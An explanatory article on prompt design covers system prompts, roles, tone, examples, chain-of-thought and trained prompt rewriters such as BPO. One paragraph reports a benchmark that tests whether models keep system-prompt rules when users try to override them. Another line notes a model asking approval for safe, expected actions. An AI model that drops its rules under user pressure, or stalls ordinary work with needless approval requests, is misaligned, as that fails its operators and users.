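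There is some evidence that models follow rules better when compliance is easy to check. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) audited a conversational agent against its system prompt in two studies that used the same model with different instructions. The agent's behavior changed with the instructions on length and giving advice, both of which researchers can count. Rules about its manner had less effect. The agent validated users in 84 percent of its turns under a mild caution against doing so, and in 52 percent under a stronger one. The participants also differed between the studies, so the wording may not explain the whole drop. One instruction that appeared in only one of the two prompts made no difference.

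The last part of a first prompt covers length. OpenAI recommends telling the model to keep the conclusion, the evidence for it, any important caveat and the next action in a short answer, and to cut introductions, repetition and generic reassurance first. Anthropic advises keeping answers short by leaving out details that wouldn't change what the reader does next, and warns against compressing sentences into fragments and abbreviations.

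Before running the prompt, the developer can ask a colleague who knows little about the task to follow the instructions, a test suggested in Anthropic's guide. If the colleague is confused, the model probably will be too. The test takes a few minutes and is good for finding missing facts, but it can't show how a particular model tends to respond.

### System prompt or user message

Instructions that apply to every conversation belong in the system prompt. These include the desired outcome, the company's policies and the reasons for them, the tone, and what even a short answer must include. Anthropic also puts the assistant's role there. The user message contains the question, the facts of the case, and any request that applies only once. Someone using an ordinary chatbot usually controls only the user message, so everything goes there.

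The main argument for this division is that the developer writes the system prompt once and can't foresee what users will request. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes a rule that failed for this reason. The system prompt of Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, once limited code comments to one short line. That was wrong for users with their own preferences and for complicated code that needed a longer explanation. The new version tells the model to match the surrounding code, including how heavily it is commented. If a developer can think of ordinary requests for which a rule would be wrong, the rule needs a condition or belongs in the user message.

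Cost is another reason to put stable text first. A provider can reuse its computation on an opening stretch of text that stays the same between requests, and it charges less for that stretch. OpenAI therefore advises this order, with user-specific text last. With GPT-6.2, OpenAI's interface now places its separate "instructions" field after the rest of the input, so *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to put reusable instructions in a developer message at the very start and to keep the field for guidance on a single request.

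Anthropic recommends putting long documents near the top of the prompt, above the question and the instructions, and says that this improves performance on all its models. OpenAI recommends putting material that changes between requests last, mainly to reduce cost and response time. If each request includes a different document, a developer can't fully follow both recommendations and has to test which order works better.

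Putting instructions in the system message rather than the user message does not clearly make models follow them more closely. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) tested precise, checkable instructions in the system message and at the start of the user message. Most of the leading models it tested did worse when the instructions were in the system message. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models 160 rules for an essay, either in the system message or in the user message. Moving the rules to the user message raised compliance by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku and 5.1 points for one Qwen model. It lowered compliance by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash and 1.8 points for another Qwen model, and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5.

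Closer compliance isn't always better. *SCOPE* (2025) gave guidelines to an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, and tested it on GAIA, a set of questions that require research and tool use. The agent answered 33 percent of the questions correctly without the guidelines, 46 percent with them in the system prompt, and 41 percent with them in the user message. It made fewer errors along the way when they were in the user message, but *SCOPE* hypothesizes that it followed them too strictly there and stopped before finding the answer. Splitting the guidelines between the two places lowered accuracy to 36 percent. The placement of a long list of rules is therefore worth testing on the model in use.

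### An illustration in three drafts

The following example and its responses are invented. A company that sells a $12 monthly subscription wants an assistant to answer billing questions. Each draft is a system prompt. The company's software adds the customer's account record to the user message.

The first draft is short:

> You are a friendly support assistant. Help customers with billing problems. Be concise.

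A customer writes that two $12 charges have appeared on their card this month. The assistant responds: "So sorry about that! Duplicate charges are refunded automatically within a few days." The company has no such policy. The model lacked the real one and supplied something plausible, and "friendly" produced an apology before anyone had established that there was a mistake. The edit adds the outcome and the missing facts. The developer, alarmed by the invented refund, also adds some rules in capital letters:

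> Resolve the customer's billing question using the account record. The record marks each payment as completed or pending. A pending payment is a hold on the card, which the bank releases within five business days. If the record shows two completed payments for the same month, open a case with the billing team. CRITICAL: You MUST NEVER promise a refund. ALWAYS ask for the invoice number. Be concise.

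The assistant now reads the record correctly and tells the customer, "One of the two charges is only pending. What is your invoice number?" It leaves out the five days, which is what the customer most needs to know, and asks for a number it has no use for. Another customer, who only wants to know when the next payment is due, also gets a request for an invoice number and a warning that the assistant can't promise a refund. The edit keeps the first paragraph, gives the two rules a reason and a condition, and replaces "Be concise" with a description of what to keep:

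> Only the billing team can approve refunds, and customers may spend money they expect to get back. If you open a case, tell the customer that the team will review the payment and reply within two business days. Ask for an invoice number only if the record doesn't show which payment the customer means. Begin by naming the charge and saying what happened to it. Keep any date the customer should wait for, and say what to do if nothing has changed by then. Leave out thanks, general reassurance and background.

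The first customer now learns that the second charge is a hold, that it should disappear within five business days, and that they should write again if it doesn't. The remaining fault is that when someone asks about a double payment and an unfamiliar $2 tax charge in the same message, the assistant explains only the double payment, because the prompt refers to "the charge". The edit adds one sentence: "Do this for every charge the customer asks about."

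Each edit came from reading one or two responses, so any edit could have made other responses worse. The developer would still need to compare the final draft with the first on the held-out requests.

### Signs of a badly written instruction

The ignored tax charge is an example of literal compliance, in which the model follows the exact wording of an instruction when the developer meant something broader. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 doesn't extend an instruction from one item to the next unless the prompt states its scope, for example by asking for the same formatting in every section. Literal compliance can also look like a loss of ability. When a prompt for reviewing code includes "only report high-severity issues", the model may find just as many bugs as before but leave the minor ones out of its report. Developers can fix this by replacing a word like "important" with a concrete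 threshold, such as any bug that could cause incorrect behavior or a failed test.

Polite phrasing can also make a request ambiguous. A user who asks Claude "can you suggest some changes" may get suggestions when they wanted the changes made, so Anthropic recommends direct wording such as "Change this function". OpenAI describes a similar problem with GPT-6 Astra and offers a sample system prompt instruction to treat phrases such as "can you" and "help me" as requests for action. This saves users from learning the right phrasing, but it would be a poor rule for a product whose users often want only an opinion.

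The opposite fault is over-triggering, in which the model applies a rule where it doesn't belong, as happened with the invoice number in the second draft. Developers often wrote "CRITICAL" and "MUST" in prompts for earlier models that underused tools such as web search. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt and may now use those tools too often. It recommends changing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." to "Use this tool when...". OpenAI reserves words such as "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" for rules without exceptions, such as safety rules and required output fields. For matters of judgment, it prefers rules that specify which action fits which situation. It also advises stating each instruction once, because repeating "ask first" can make GPT-5.6 ask for approval of safe, expected actions.

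Firm wording can still help when users will push against a rule. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) tested requests that conflicted with a rule in the system prompt, using three strengths of wording on the same 99 scenarios. On average, models obeyed the rule 78.3 percent of the time with the simple wording, 93.2 percent with a stricter wording that explicitly rejected attempts to override it, and 85.0 percent with the strictest. The models differed widely. Between the second and strictest wordings, compliance fell from 88.6 to 41.1 percent for DeepSeek V3.1 but rose from 70.6 to 82.0 percent for a large Qwen model. Stronger wording is therefore worth trying on the few rules that users will test, but the strongest wording may not be the best.

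When answers are too brief, the cause is often the instruction "be concise". OpenAI warns that the phrase can make answers too short with GPT-5.6, which already tends to write less than GPT-5.5. It gives similar advice for GPT-6.2 Astra. The effect also varies widely between models. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), identical instructions to answer briefly shortened large models' responses by 60 percent and small models' by only 15 percent.

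Asking for brevity can make answers less accurate, and how much depends on the questions. *Ensuring Reproducibility in Generative AI Systems for General Use Cases* (2025) added "Please write as concisely as possible" to the system prompt. Conciseness rose by 12.4 points and correctness fell by 1.7, which is a good trade for many products. But Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025), in *Phare*, found larger losses on questions that tested resistance to misinformation, some of them based on satirical news stories. One question asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. Under instructions such as "Answer the question briefly", 11 of 17 models did significantly worse than under neutral instructions, by up to 20 percent.

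Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that a brief answer leaves no room for the explanation needed to reject a false claim. When a question treats a joke story as true, a model can answer with a country's name in one word, but it needs at least a sentence to explain that the story is a joke. A billing assistant faces the same problem when a customer asks for a refund of a charge that never went through. If its prompt asks for short answers, the prompt should also tell the model to correct any mistaken assumption in the question, even if that makes the answer longer.

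## What roles, examples, formatting and requests to reason add

The final draft of the billing prompt consisted of an outcome, some facts and a few rules. Developers often add other parts, such as a sentence telling the model it is an expert, sample answers, tags, or a request to think step by step. Most tests of these parts count correct answers to exam-like questions. In a few, a judge rates longer responses, and the results are often different.

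### Roles

Tests with fixed answers give little support to the hope that telling a model "you are an expert" will make it know more or reason better. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested expert roles of different lengths. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, accuracy was 71.6 percent without a role, 68.0 percent with a very short one and 66.3 percent with a long one. In *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, expert roles usually helped or made no significant difference, but irrelevant details in the description could lower performance by almost 30 points.

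Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, compared eight prompting techniques on ten sets of multiple-choice questions. On eight models running without built-in reasoning, a request to think step by step raised accuracy by 4.41 points over a direct prompt. When the request included the words "as a reliability engineer", the gain was 4.25 points, so the role didn't help. But the questions also covered medicine and physics, and a better-matched role might have helped.

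Roles have a clearer effect on how a response reads. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) put 1,140 open-ended questions to GPT-4o mini and had an LLM judge score six qualities of each response from one to five. With a role matched to the question, the score for depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.92, while clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55. The average across the six barely changed, from 4.39 to 4.38.

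The matched role helped slightly when users wanted advice, for example about chest pain, and hurt when they wanted an explanation, for example of how higher interest rates bring down inflation. Responses to prompts with roles were also longer, which may have influenced the judge.

In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on requests based on real conversations in which users had assigned a role. They wrote each request with and without the role and added the same checkable rules to both versions, such as a word limit or a fixed closing phrase. An LLM judge scored expert depth on a five-point scale. The role raised the score by 0.9 to 1.0 points for four Qwen models, 0.5 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.4 for GPT-5.4, but did not change it significantly for Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Llama 3.3. In direct comparisons on depth, available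 for six of the eight models, the response with the role won 66 to 76 percent of the time.

Adding a role made the models worse at following rules. GPT-5.4 followed all the added rules in 78 percent of cases without a role and 58 percent with one. Across all eight models, the rate fell by 17 to 30 percentage points. A program checked the rules, so a judge's taste can't explain the drop, and response length didn't explain it either. The drop was largest for rules about the content of the response.

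Responses to prompts that assigned a role also tended to contain more statistics, institutions and studies that nothing in the conversation supported. This seems to be because those responses were longer, since the difference disappeared when Ji and colleagues adjusted for length.

This seems to contradict Hu and colleagues, who found that long expert roles improved scores in five of the eight categories of MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks that an LLM judge grades. They attributed the gains to better formatting and tone. Both results can be true, because an email written by a "professional writer" can have a proper subject line and a courteous opening and still exceed its word limit.

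Anthropic's guide recommends a role to focus the model's behavior and tone. The tests support this advice for tone and depth but contradict the common assumption that a role also makes answers more correct. The fourth report in the Wharton School's "Prompting Science" series, by Basil and colleagues (2025), is titled *Playing Pretend: Expert Personas Don't Improve Factual Accuracy*. A developer can still say what the assistant is for, since "you answer customers' billing questions" describes the job without claiming expertise.

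### Politeness, threats and flattery

The first report in the Wharton series compared "Please" with "I order you" and found large effects on single questions that balanced out over the whole set. Later studies disagree about whether polite wording raises or lowers accuracy. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, rewrote 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones for ChatGPT-4o. Accuracy rose from 80.8 percent with very polite wording to 84.8 percent with very rude wording. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) found the opposite tendency in GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. Neutral or very polite prompts did better than very rude ones in 27 of 36 comparisons, but few of the differences were statistically significant.

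The small number of questions may explain much of the disagreement. A difference of four points on 50 questions is only two questions. Suppose the effect of rudeness varies across questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, which is modest compared with the swings in the Wharton report. The average over 50 questions then has a standard error of $20/\sqrt{50}$, or about 2.8 points, so a different set of 50 could easily reverse the result.

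Tone may still affect some models differently. A later study with the same main title, *Mind Your Tone* (2026), reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with a threatening tone. It conjectures that the threat led the model to put more effort into reasoning.

Threats and rewards have been popular in programming prompts. In *Do Influence Tactics Matter?*, Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) wrote eight versions of a coding request based on research into how people influence coworkers. One version warned of "very negative consequences", another promised to credit the model and adopt its solution, and another praised its skill. A plain request served as the control. Five open-weight models produced about 180,000 solutions to competition problems and to real bugs in public software projects.

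The prompt versions that applied pressure were associated with less correct and less secure code. The researchers propose that models learn statistical links between a way of asking and a style of answer, so demanding language might produce shorter, more hurried work. They don't suggest that models feel pressure. They also cite earlier research in which GPT-4 gave longer and more positive responses to politer prompts. A polite prompt may therefore change the tone of a response even if it doesn't change its accuracy.

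### Tags, layout and answer format

Tags are labels placed before and after part of a prompt, such as a customer's email. Anthropic recommends them for prompts that mix instructions, examples and documents. They show the model where a document ends and the instructions resume, which should matter more in a long prompt than in a short question.

Formatting instructions measurably affect performance. In the first Wharton report, Meincke and colleagues found that GPT-4o did worse when they removed a line telling it to begin with "The correct answer is". They warn that the effect can differ between models and tasks.

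Some of the effects in such studies come from the program that scores the answers. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B one solved problem as an example to follow when answering school mathematics questions. The scoring program looked for the final number after four hash marks, as in the solved problem, and counted only 3.0 percent of the answers as correct. When the researchers instead prompted the model to state only its final number, the figure was 86.9 percent. Most of the apparent failures were therefore answers in the wrong format.

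An explicit instruction about the format made the answers readable by the program, raising its count to 83.3 percent. But it also slightly lowered accuracy under the more forgiving method, from 86.9 to 83.4 percent.

The rule for extracting an answer from the model's output can also distort a comparison of prompts. Preet and colleagues tested a technique in which the model first invents and answers similar questions. Taking the first answer in the output instead of the last changed that technique's measured accuracy by more than 30 points, but changed the accuracy of the other techniques by no more than 0.2 points.

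If software will parse the responses, a developer should specify the format exactly and count responses that fail to parse separately from wrong answers. If people will read them, layout is a matter of preference, which the developer can measure with a paired comparison.

### Few-shot examples

Few-shot examples show the model what a good answer looks like, which is useful when the format or standard is hard to describe. Unlike base models, today's chatbots can answer questions without examples, and including them can make the answers worse.

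Pushkin and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with three small models. Mathstral specializes in mathematics, Qwen2.5 is a general model with strong reasoning scores, and Llama 3.1 has no such specialization. The researchers compared giving a model only the problem with adding one to 16 randomly chosen solved problems to the prompt. The solutions were either human-written ones from the dataset or the model's own.

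| Model | No examples | Human-written solutions | Model's own solutions | "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8% | 72–74% | 82–84% | 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6% | 81–88% | 89–90% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% | 78–80% | 73–78% | 81.4% |

The human-written solutions lowered Mathstral's score by about ten points, while its own solutions lowered it very little. The difference suggests that much of the harm comes from imitating an unfamiliar way of writing out a solution. Both kinds of example helped Llama because without them it sometimes gave an answer before working it out. A five-word request to think worked at least as well as the human-written solutions on all three models.

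Mistral reports that Mathstral scored 77.1 percent on GSM8K with examples in the prompt, so the company's standard test understated what its model could do. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) similarly concludes that worked examples mainly align the format of the output and do little for the reasoning of strong models.

Examples can still help a lot on unfamiliar tasks. In *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* (2025), GPT-4o correctly answered 52 percent of a difficult set of questions about materials-science images without examples and 74 percent with 16 examples. Adding examples made one Qwen model notably worse. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested reasoning from statements such as "birds fly", which hold in general but have exceptions. Examples raised Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy by 25 points and GPT-4o's by 16, but most models that already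 did well barely changed.

Text classification follows the same pattern. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) found that four examples typically improved GPT-5.2's performance by 1 to 3 percent, and by nearly 4 percent on detecting sarcasm. The much smaller Qwen3-8B often improved by more than 10 percent, although it did worse on one task.

Developers give conflicting advice about including examples in prompts. Anthropic recommends a few, especially to steer format, tone and structure. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, advised users of its reasoning model R1 to leave them out because they consistently worsened its performance. Independent evidence supports DeepSeek's advice. On a set of altered logic puzzles in *Absurd World* (2026), a version of R1 answered every question correctly without examples and between 88 and 98 percent with them.

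The two companies may be describing different benefits. Anthropic's advice is reasonable for making a customer-service reply sound right, which accuracy tests can't measure. But the tests contradict any general expectation that examples also make a capable model more accurate. For a task the model already does well, a developer should start without examples and add them if the responses have the wrong form.

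### Asking the model to reason

If a model writes out an intermediate result, it can use that result in the next step. Pushkin and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 how much water was in a mixture of two drinks after a spill. It began with "16 liters", worked out the correct figure of 15, then kept calculating until it got 16 again. A chain-of-thought prompt such as "Let's think step by step" encourages the model to work through the problem before it answers.

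In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) analyzed more than 100 papers and tested 14 models. They found that writing out the reasoning helped mainly with mathematics and logic. On MMLU, it made almost no difference unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. On one set of questions about general statements with exceptions, a chain-of-thought prompt lowered accuracy by an average of 11 points among models that had scored above 75 percent without it.

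In the second Wharton report, *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested the prompt "Think step by step" on eight models from 2024 and 2025. They compared it with a prompt that told the model to answer directly, without any explanation or thinking, and asked each of 198 difficult science questions 25 times under each condition. Among models without built-in reasoning, the average improvement from the step-by-step prompt ranged from 4.4 percent for GPT-4o mini, which was not statistically significant, to 13.5 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

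The models also became less consistent. When a question counted only if all 25 answers were correct, the step-by-step prompt lowered the score of Gemini 1.5 Pro by 17.2 percent. A small loss on easy questions can have this effect. If a model answers a question correctly 99.9 percent of the time, it has a 98 percent chance of getting it right all 25 times. If its accuracy drops to 98 percent, that chance falls to 60 percent ($0.98^{25} \approx 0.60$). The drop barely changes average accuracy, and large gains on hard questions can easily outweigh it.

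The report also tested reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before they respond. The same prompt improved o3-mini by 2.9 percent and o4-mini by 3.1 percent, but made Gemini 2.5 Flash 3.3 percent worse. Responses took 20 to 80 percent longer, a delay that a developer would rarely accept for so small a gain.

Preet and colleagues found the same contrast on a larger scale. Five different requests to reason, some with elaborate instructions to make a plan or recall similar problems, raised accuracy by 3.9 to 4.7 points on the models without built-in reasoning. The differences among the five were not statistically significant. On four open-weight models with reasoning switched on, none of these requests changed accuracy by more than about half a point.

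Turning on reasoning often improved scores more than any prompt did. It added 12.7 points for GPT-5.4 but only 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4. Raising the reasoning limit from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens added only another 0.5 to 2.1 points, partly because the models left most of the larger allowance unused.

### Direct answers that already contain reasoning

All these gains depend on what they are measured against. To measure what reasoning adds, a researcher needs answers produced without reasoning, and asking for the answer alone may not produce them. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found that in 16 of the 20 published comparisons they examined, nothing stopped the model from writing out its reasoning anyway.

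They tested 36 models: 29 open-weight models with up to 35 billion weights, six larger ones, and Alibaba's commercial model Qwen4-Max with its reasoning mode off. Each model answered the same questions in three ways:

- With chain-of-thought, the prompt asked it to think step by step.
- For a requested direct answer, the prompt asked for the final answer without any working.
- For a forced direct answer, the researchers wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and allowed at most 16 more tokens, too few for much reasoning.

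The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500 (competition mathematics problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (which tests logic and language). The researchers repeated them with 24 randomly drawn prompt templates that differed in wording and separators, so that the result wouldn't depend on one particular phrasing.

Many models reasoned when asked not to. When asked for only an answer, the 29 models in the main group wrote more than 16 tokens 43 percent of the time on each mathematics test and 32 percent of the time on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, the rate ranged from 0 to 100 percent across models. A judge model read a sample of the answers and found reasoning in about two-thirds of the long mathematics answers and at most 1 percent of the short ones. When the prompt said "Do not show any working under any circumstances", a third of the answers were still long.

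The reasoning improved accuracy. On MATH-500, long requested answers were correct 38.0 percent of the time, compared with 17.7 percent for forced answers and 46.9 percent for chain-of-thought answers to the same questions. Short requested answers scored about the same as forced ones.

This pattern leads to a simple correction. Let $C$, $R$ and $F$ be a model's accuracy with chain-of-thought, with requested answers and with forced answers, and let $w$ be the share of its requested answers that are long. If long answers score like chain-of-thought and short ones like forced answers, then

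$$R = wC + (1-w)F, \quad\text{so}\quad C - R = (1-w)(C-F).$$

If a model always reasons even when asked not to, $w = 1$ and chain-of-thought seems to add nothing, however much the reasoning helps. Qwen4-Max came close to this on MATH-500, where 79 percent of its answers were long even when it was asked to answer directly. It gained 2.7 points from chain-of-thought compared with requested direct answers and 16.0 points compared with forced ones. With $w = 0.79$, the formula predicts a gain over requested answers of about 0.21 × 16.0, or 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7.

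The choice of baseline also changed comparisons between models. For about one pair of models in five, the model that gained more from chain-of-thought under one baseline gained less under the other. On MATH-500, more capable models gained far more than less capable ones when the baseline was forced answers, but the gain was almost unrelated to capability when the baseline was requested answers.

Few-shot examples gave an even clearer reversal. Ariel and colleagues placed five GSM8K questions, each followed only by its answer, before the real one. Accuracy fell by 5.67 points on average when the researchers requested a direct answer, and rose by 2.87 points when they forced one. Under the request, the examples led the models to stop writing out their work. The share of long answers fell from 43.7 to 4.0 percent, and the models lost the benefit of that reasoning. When the researchers forced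 a direct answer, the models could not reason first with or without the examples.

Some long answers only restated the question, so $w$ overstates how often models reason. The correction also failed on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several passages, where chain-of-thought helped little and many correct answers were long names. Starting the model's reply for it can also change its behavior, so a forced answer isn't a perfect measure of how the model performs without reasoning.

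These results complicate the claim that prompting no longer matters. Preet and colleagues say technique has only a minor effect, and *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) retested roles, examples and chain-of-thought prompts on successive models. But a small gain from "think step by step" can mean that the model was already reasoning, so it doesn't show that reasoning is useless or that the model ignores its prompt. In *ReasonLab*, the direct prompt was a request for the answer alone, so the gain of about four points may understate the value of reasoning.

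A prompt can lower accuracy by suppressing reasoning. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) disabled the thinking mode of five models and strictly instructed them to give only the answer. Accuracy on open-ended tasks fell by about 15 points on average, even though the models often failed to comply. A developer who wants short output could cause a similar loss by accident. It would be safer to let the model reason first and have the software show the user only the final answer.

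For ordinary chatbot use, the requested answer is the relevant baseline, so the realistic gain for Qwen4-Max is 2.7 points. A forced answer matters to developers whose software cuts the model off after a few words. Ariel and colleagues advise measuring against the kind of answer the product will use and reporting how often it came back long. Three leading developers no longer let users switch off reasoning in their flagship models, so testers can get a direct answer from those models only by asking for it or starting it themselves.

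### Which parts to test

| Part of the prompt | Likely effect | When to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Little or no gain in accuracy; often more depth and less clarity; may weaken exact rules | When users want expert advice or a particular tone, with a program checking any exact rules |
| Politeness, flattery and promised credit | No consistent effect on accuracy; may change the tone of the response | Rarely |
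| Threats | Associated with worse code in one large study | Rarely; leave them out by default |
| Tags and layout | Separate documents from instructions; a stated format makes answers readable by software | When the prompt contains long documents or software reads the response |
| Few-shot examples | Set the format; help with unfamiliar tasks; can lower accuracy on familiar ones | When the format is hard to describe or the model fails without them |
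| Chain-of-thought prompt | Helps with mathematics and logic if the model doesn't already reason; little effect on reasoning models | When built-in reasoning is off, against the model's ordinary response |
| Request for the answer alone | Shorter responses; can greatly lower accuracy on problems that need working | Before using it on any such problem |

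## Rewriting each request automatically

A developer can test every line of a system prompt, but users write their own messages, and many of these are short or vague. One remedy is to have a second, usually smaller model rewrite each message before the main model answers it. The main model's weights stay the same, so the method also works with commercial chatbots that outsiders can't train. It produces a new prompt for every request, unlike methods that search for one prompt to use for all requests.

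### Black-Box Prompt Optimization

Researchers usually compare later rewriting methods with Black-Box Prompt Optimization (BPO), which Cheng and colleagues introduced in 2023. They started with about 14,400 requests from four public datasets, each with a preferred and a rejected response. People chose the preferred response in three of the datasets. GPT-4 chose it in the fourth, which supplied 5,000 of the pairs, about a third of the total.

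ChatGPT then received each request with both responses. It compared the responses for correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness, and edited the request to make a response like the better one more likely. Its instructions were to keep all the original information and avoid adding detailed constraints the user hadn't mentioned.

Finally, the researchers trained a rewriter on the pairs of original and edited requests. They used Llama 2 7B Chat, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, and minimized the loss

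$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log P(x_t \mid X_{\text{user}}, x_{<t}).$$

Here $X_{\text{user}}$ is the original request, $x_t$ is the $t$-th token of the edited request, $x_{<t}$ is the tokens before it, and $N$ is the edited request's length. The loss falls as the rewriter gives ChatGPT's edit a higher probability. This is ordinary next-token training, so human preferences affect the rewriter only through those edits. In use, the rewriter receives only the original request and has to predict what a better response would contain.

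One request in the paper is "Tell Me About Harry Potter". The rewritten version is a request for "a detailed overview of the Harry Potter franchise" that covers its origins, main characters, magical world and themes. After reading 500 rewrites, Cheng and colleagues described four common kinds of edit: asking for an explanation, elaborating on the request, adding hints about what to cover, and making the request safer. The first three are likely to produce longer answers.

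The preference data made a difference. When GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote requests without seeing any good and bad responses, its answers to the rewritten requests beat its answers to the originals by only 4.6 points. With BPO's rewrites, the margin was 22.0 points.

### What the reported gains mean

That 22.0 and the 10.1 for GPT-4 are wins minus losses, averaged over four test sets. GPT-4 judged the responses, and Claude v1.3 repeated the comparison as a second judge.

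| Test set | Requests | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 judge | GPT-4, GPT-4 judge | GPT-4, Claude judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna Eval | 80 | 28.7 | 6.3 | 7.6 |
| Self-Instruct Eval | 252 | 13.1 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Dolly Eval | 200 | 26.0 | 28.0 | 24.0 |
| BPO-test Eval | 200 | 20.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Average | | 22.0 | 10.1 | 9.2 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo gained on every set. Most of GPT-4's gain came from Dolly Eval, a sample of requests written by people. Its average gain on the other three sets was 4.1 points, with a margin of error of about 8 points, so rewriting may not have helped GPT-4 on those sets. The second judge found the same pattern, so a quirk of one judge probably doesn't explain it. A developer whose requests resemble Dolly's might see a large improvement from BPO, while others might see none.

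Cheng and colleagues also compared BPO with preference training on Vicuna, an early open-weight chatbot that they could train themselves. These are the margins for the version with 13 billion parameters:

| Comparison | GPT-4 judge | Claude judge |
|---|---|---|
| BPO against the original model | 13.1 | 12.8 |
| PPO training against the original model | 8.7 | 7.6 |
| DPO training against the original model | 18.1 | 9.4 |
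| BPO against PPO training | 7.9 | 9.0 |
| BPO against DPO training | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| BPO and DPO together against the original model | 32.9 | 20.4 |
| BPO and DPO together against DPO alone | 11.2 | 14.0 |

The paper's abstract says that BPO can outperform both PPO and DPO. Its lead over DPO was too small to support that, and was only 0.2 points on the smaller, 7-billion-parameter Vicuna. BPO did beat PPO, but the researchers ran PPO for a single pass over about 16,000 examples, and a more thorough attempt might have done better. The more useful finding is that rewriting still helped after DPO training, so the two methods weren't just making the same improvement on this model.

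### How much of the gain is length

A rewriter that asks for detailed overviews will tend to get long answers, which LLM judges have often favored. Cheng and colleagues told the GPT-4 judge to ignore length but didn't report how long the responses were.

A rival team, Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2024), later supplied part of the missing evidence in *PAS*. They tested BPO's rewriter on six models using AlpacaEval, with and without Dubois and colleagues' length correction, and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests. The table shows how many points BPO added to each score.

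| Main model | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | +8.5 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview (November 2023) | +5.2 | +2.9 | −0.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | +3.8 | +3.9 | +0.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +1.1 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Qwen2 72B | −0.5 | −0.2 | −3.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | +5.7 | +4.8 | +4.1 |
| Average | +4.0 | +2.1 | −0.4 |

Correcting for length cut the average AlpacaEval gain roughly in half. It removed almost all of the gain for the newest GPT-4 Turbo but hardly changed the result for the older GPT-4 or Llama 3. Most of these models were scored against a stronger model, so their scores can't be compared with the 22.0 and 10.1 above. The exception is the GPT-4 Turbo preview, which is AlpacaEval's baseline. Its responses with BPO beat its ordinary ones 55.2 percent of the time, or 52.9 percent after the correction.

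The rival method, PAS, leaves the user's message unchanged and appends a short hint about how to answer. Its raw AlpacaEval gain averaged 14.4 points, much more than BPO's, but fell to 5.2 after the correction. Human raters also gave higher average scores to responses with PAS in all eight question categories tested. This suggests that the benefit doesn't depend entirely on using an LLM as the judge, although people can favor longer answers too.

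Tests with fixed answers avoid the problem, because a judge's taste can't affect them. *Rethinking Prompt Optimizers* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested BPO's rewriter with four small open-weight models on five sets of science, mathematics and reasoning questions. The rewriter raised average accuracy by 1.8 to 4.2 points. It often asks for an explanation or a step-by-step solution, so some of this gain may be the familiar benefit of getting a model to reason before it answers, which a developer could get by adding one fixed sentence to every prompt.

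Zhu and colleagues argue that rewriters trained on the output of large models produce long prompts full of instructions, which can overwhelm a small main model. Their own rewriter learned from a small model told to be clear, precise and brief, and it beat BPO with all four models. They found that a judge shown only the prompts preferred the rewritten ones more than 95 percent of the time. Responses improved far less consistently, so how good a rewritten prompt looks is a poor guide to whether it helps.

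### Training a rewriter on the results

BPO's rewriter learns to imitate edits, whether or not a particular edit improves the main model's response. Trivedi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Align-Pro*, instead train the rewriter with reinforcement learning on the responses that its rewrites produce. Let $\rho(x' \mid x)$ be the probability that the rewriter turns the request $x$ into $x'$, and let $\pi_F$ be the frozen main model. Training looks for the rewriter that maximizes

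$$\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \rho(\cdot \mid x),\; y \sim \pi_F(\cdot \mid x')}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\rho(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \rho_0(\cdot \mid x)\right).$$

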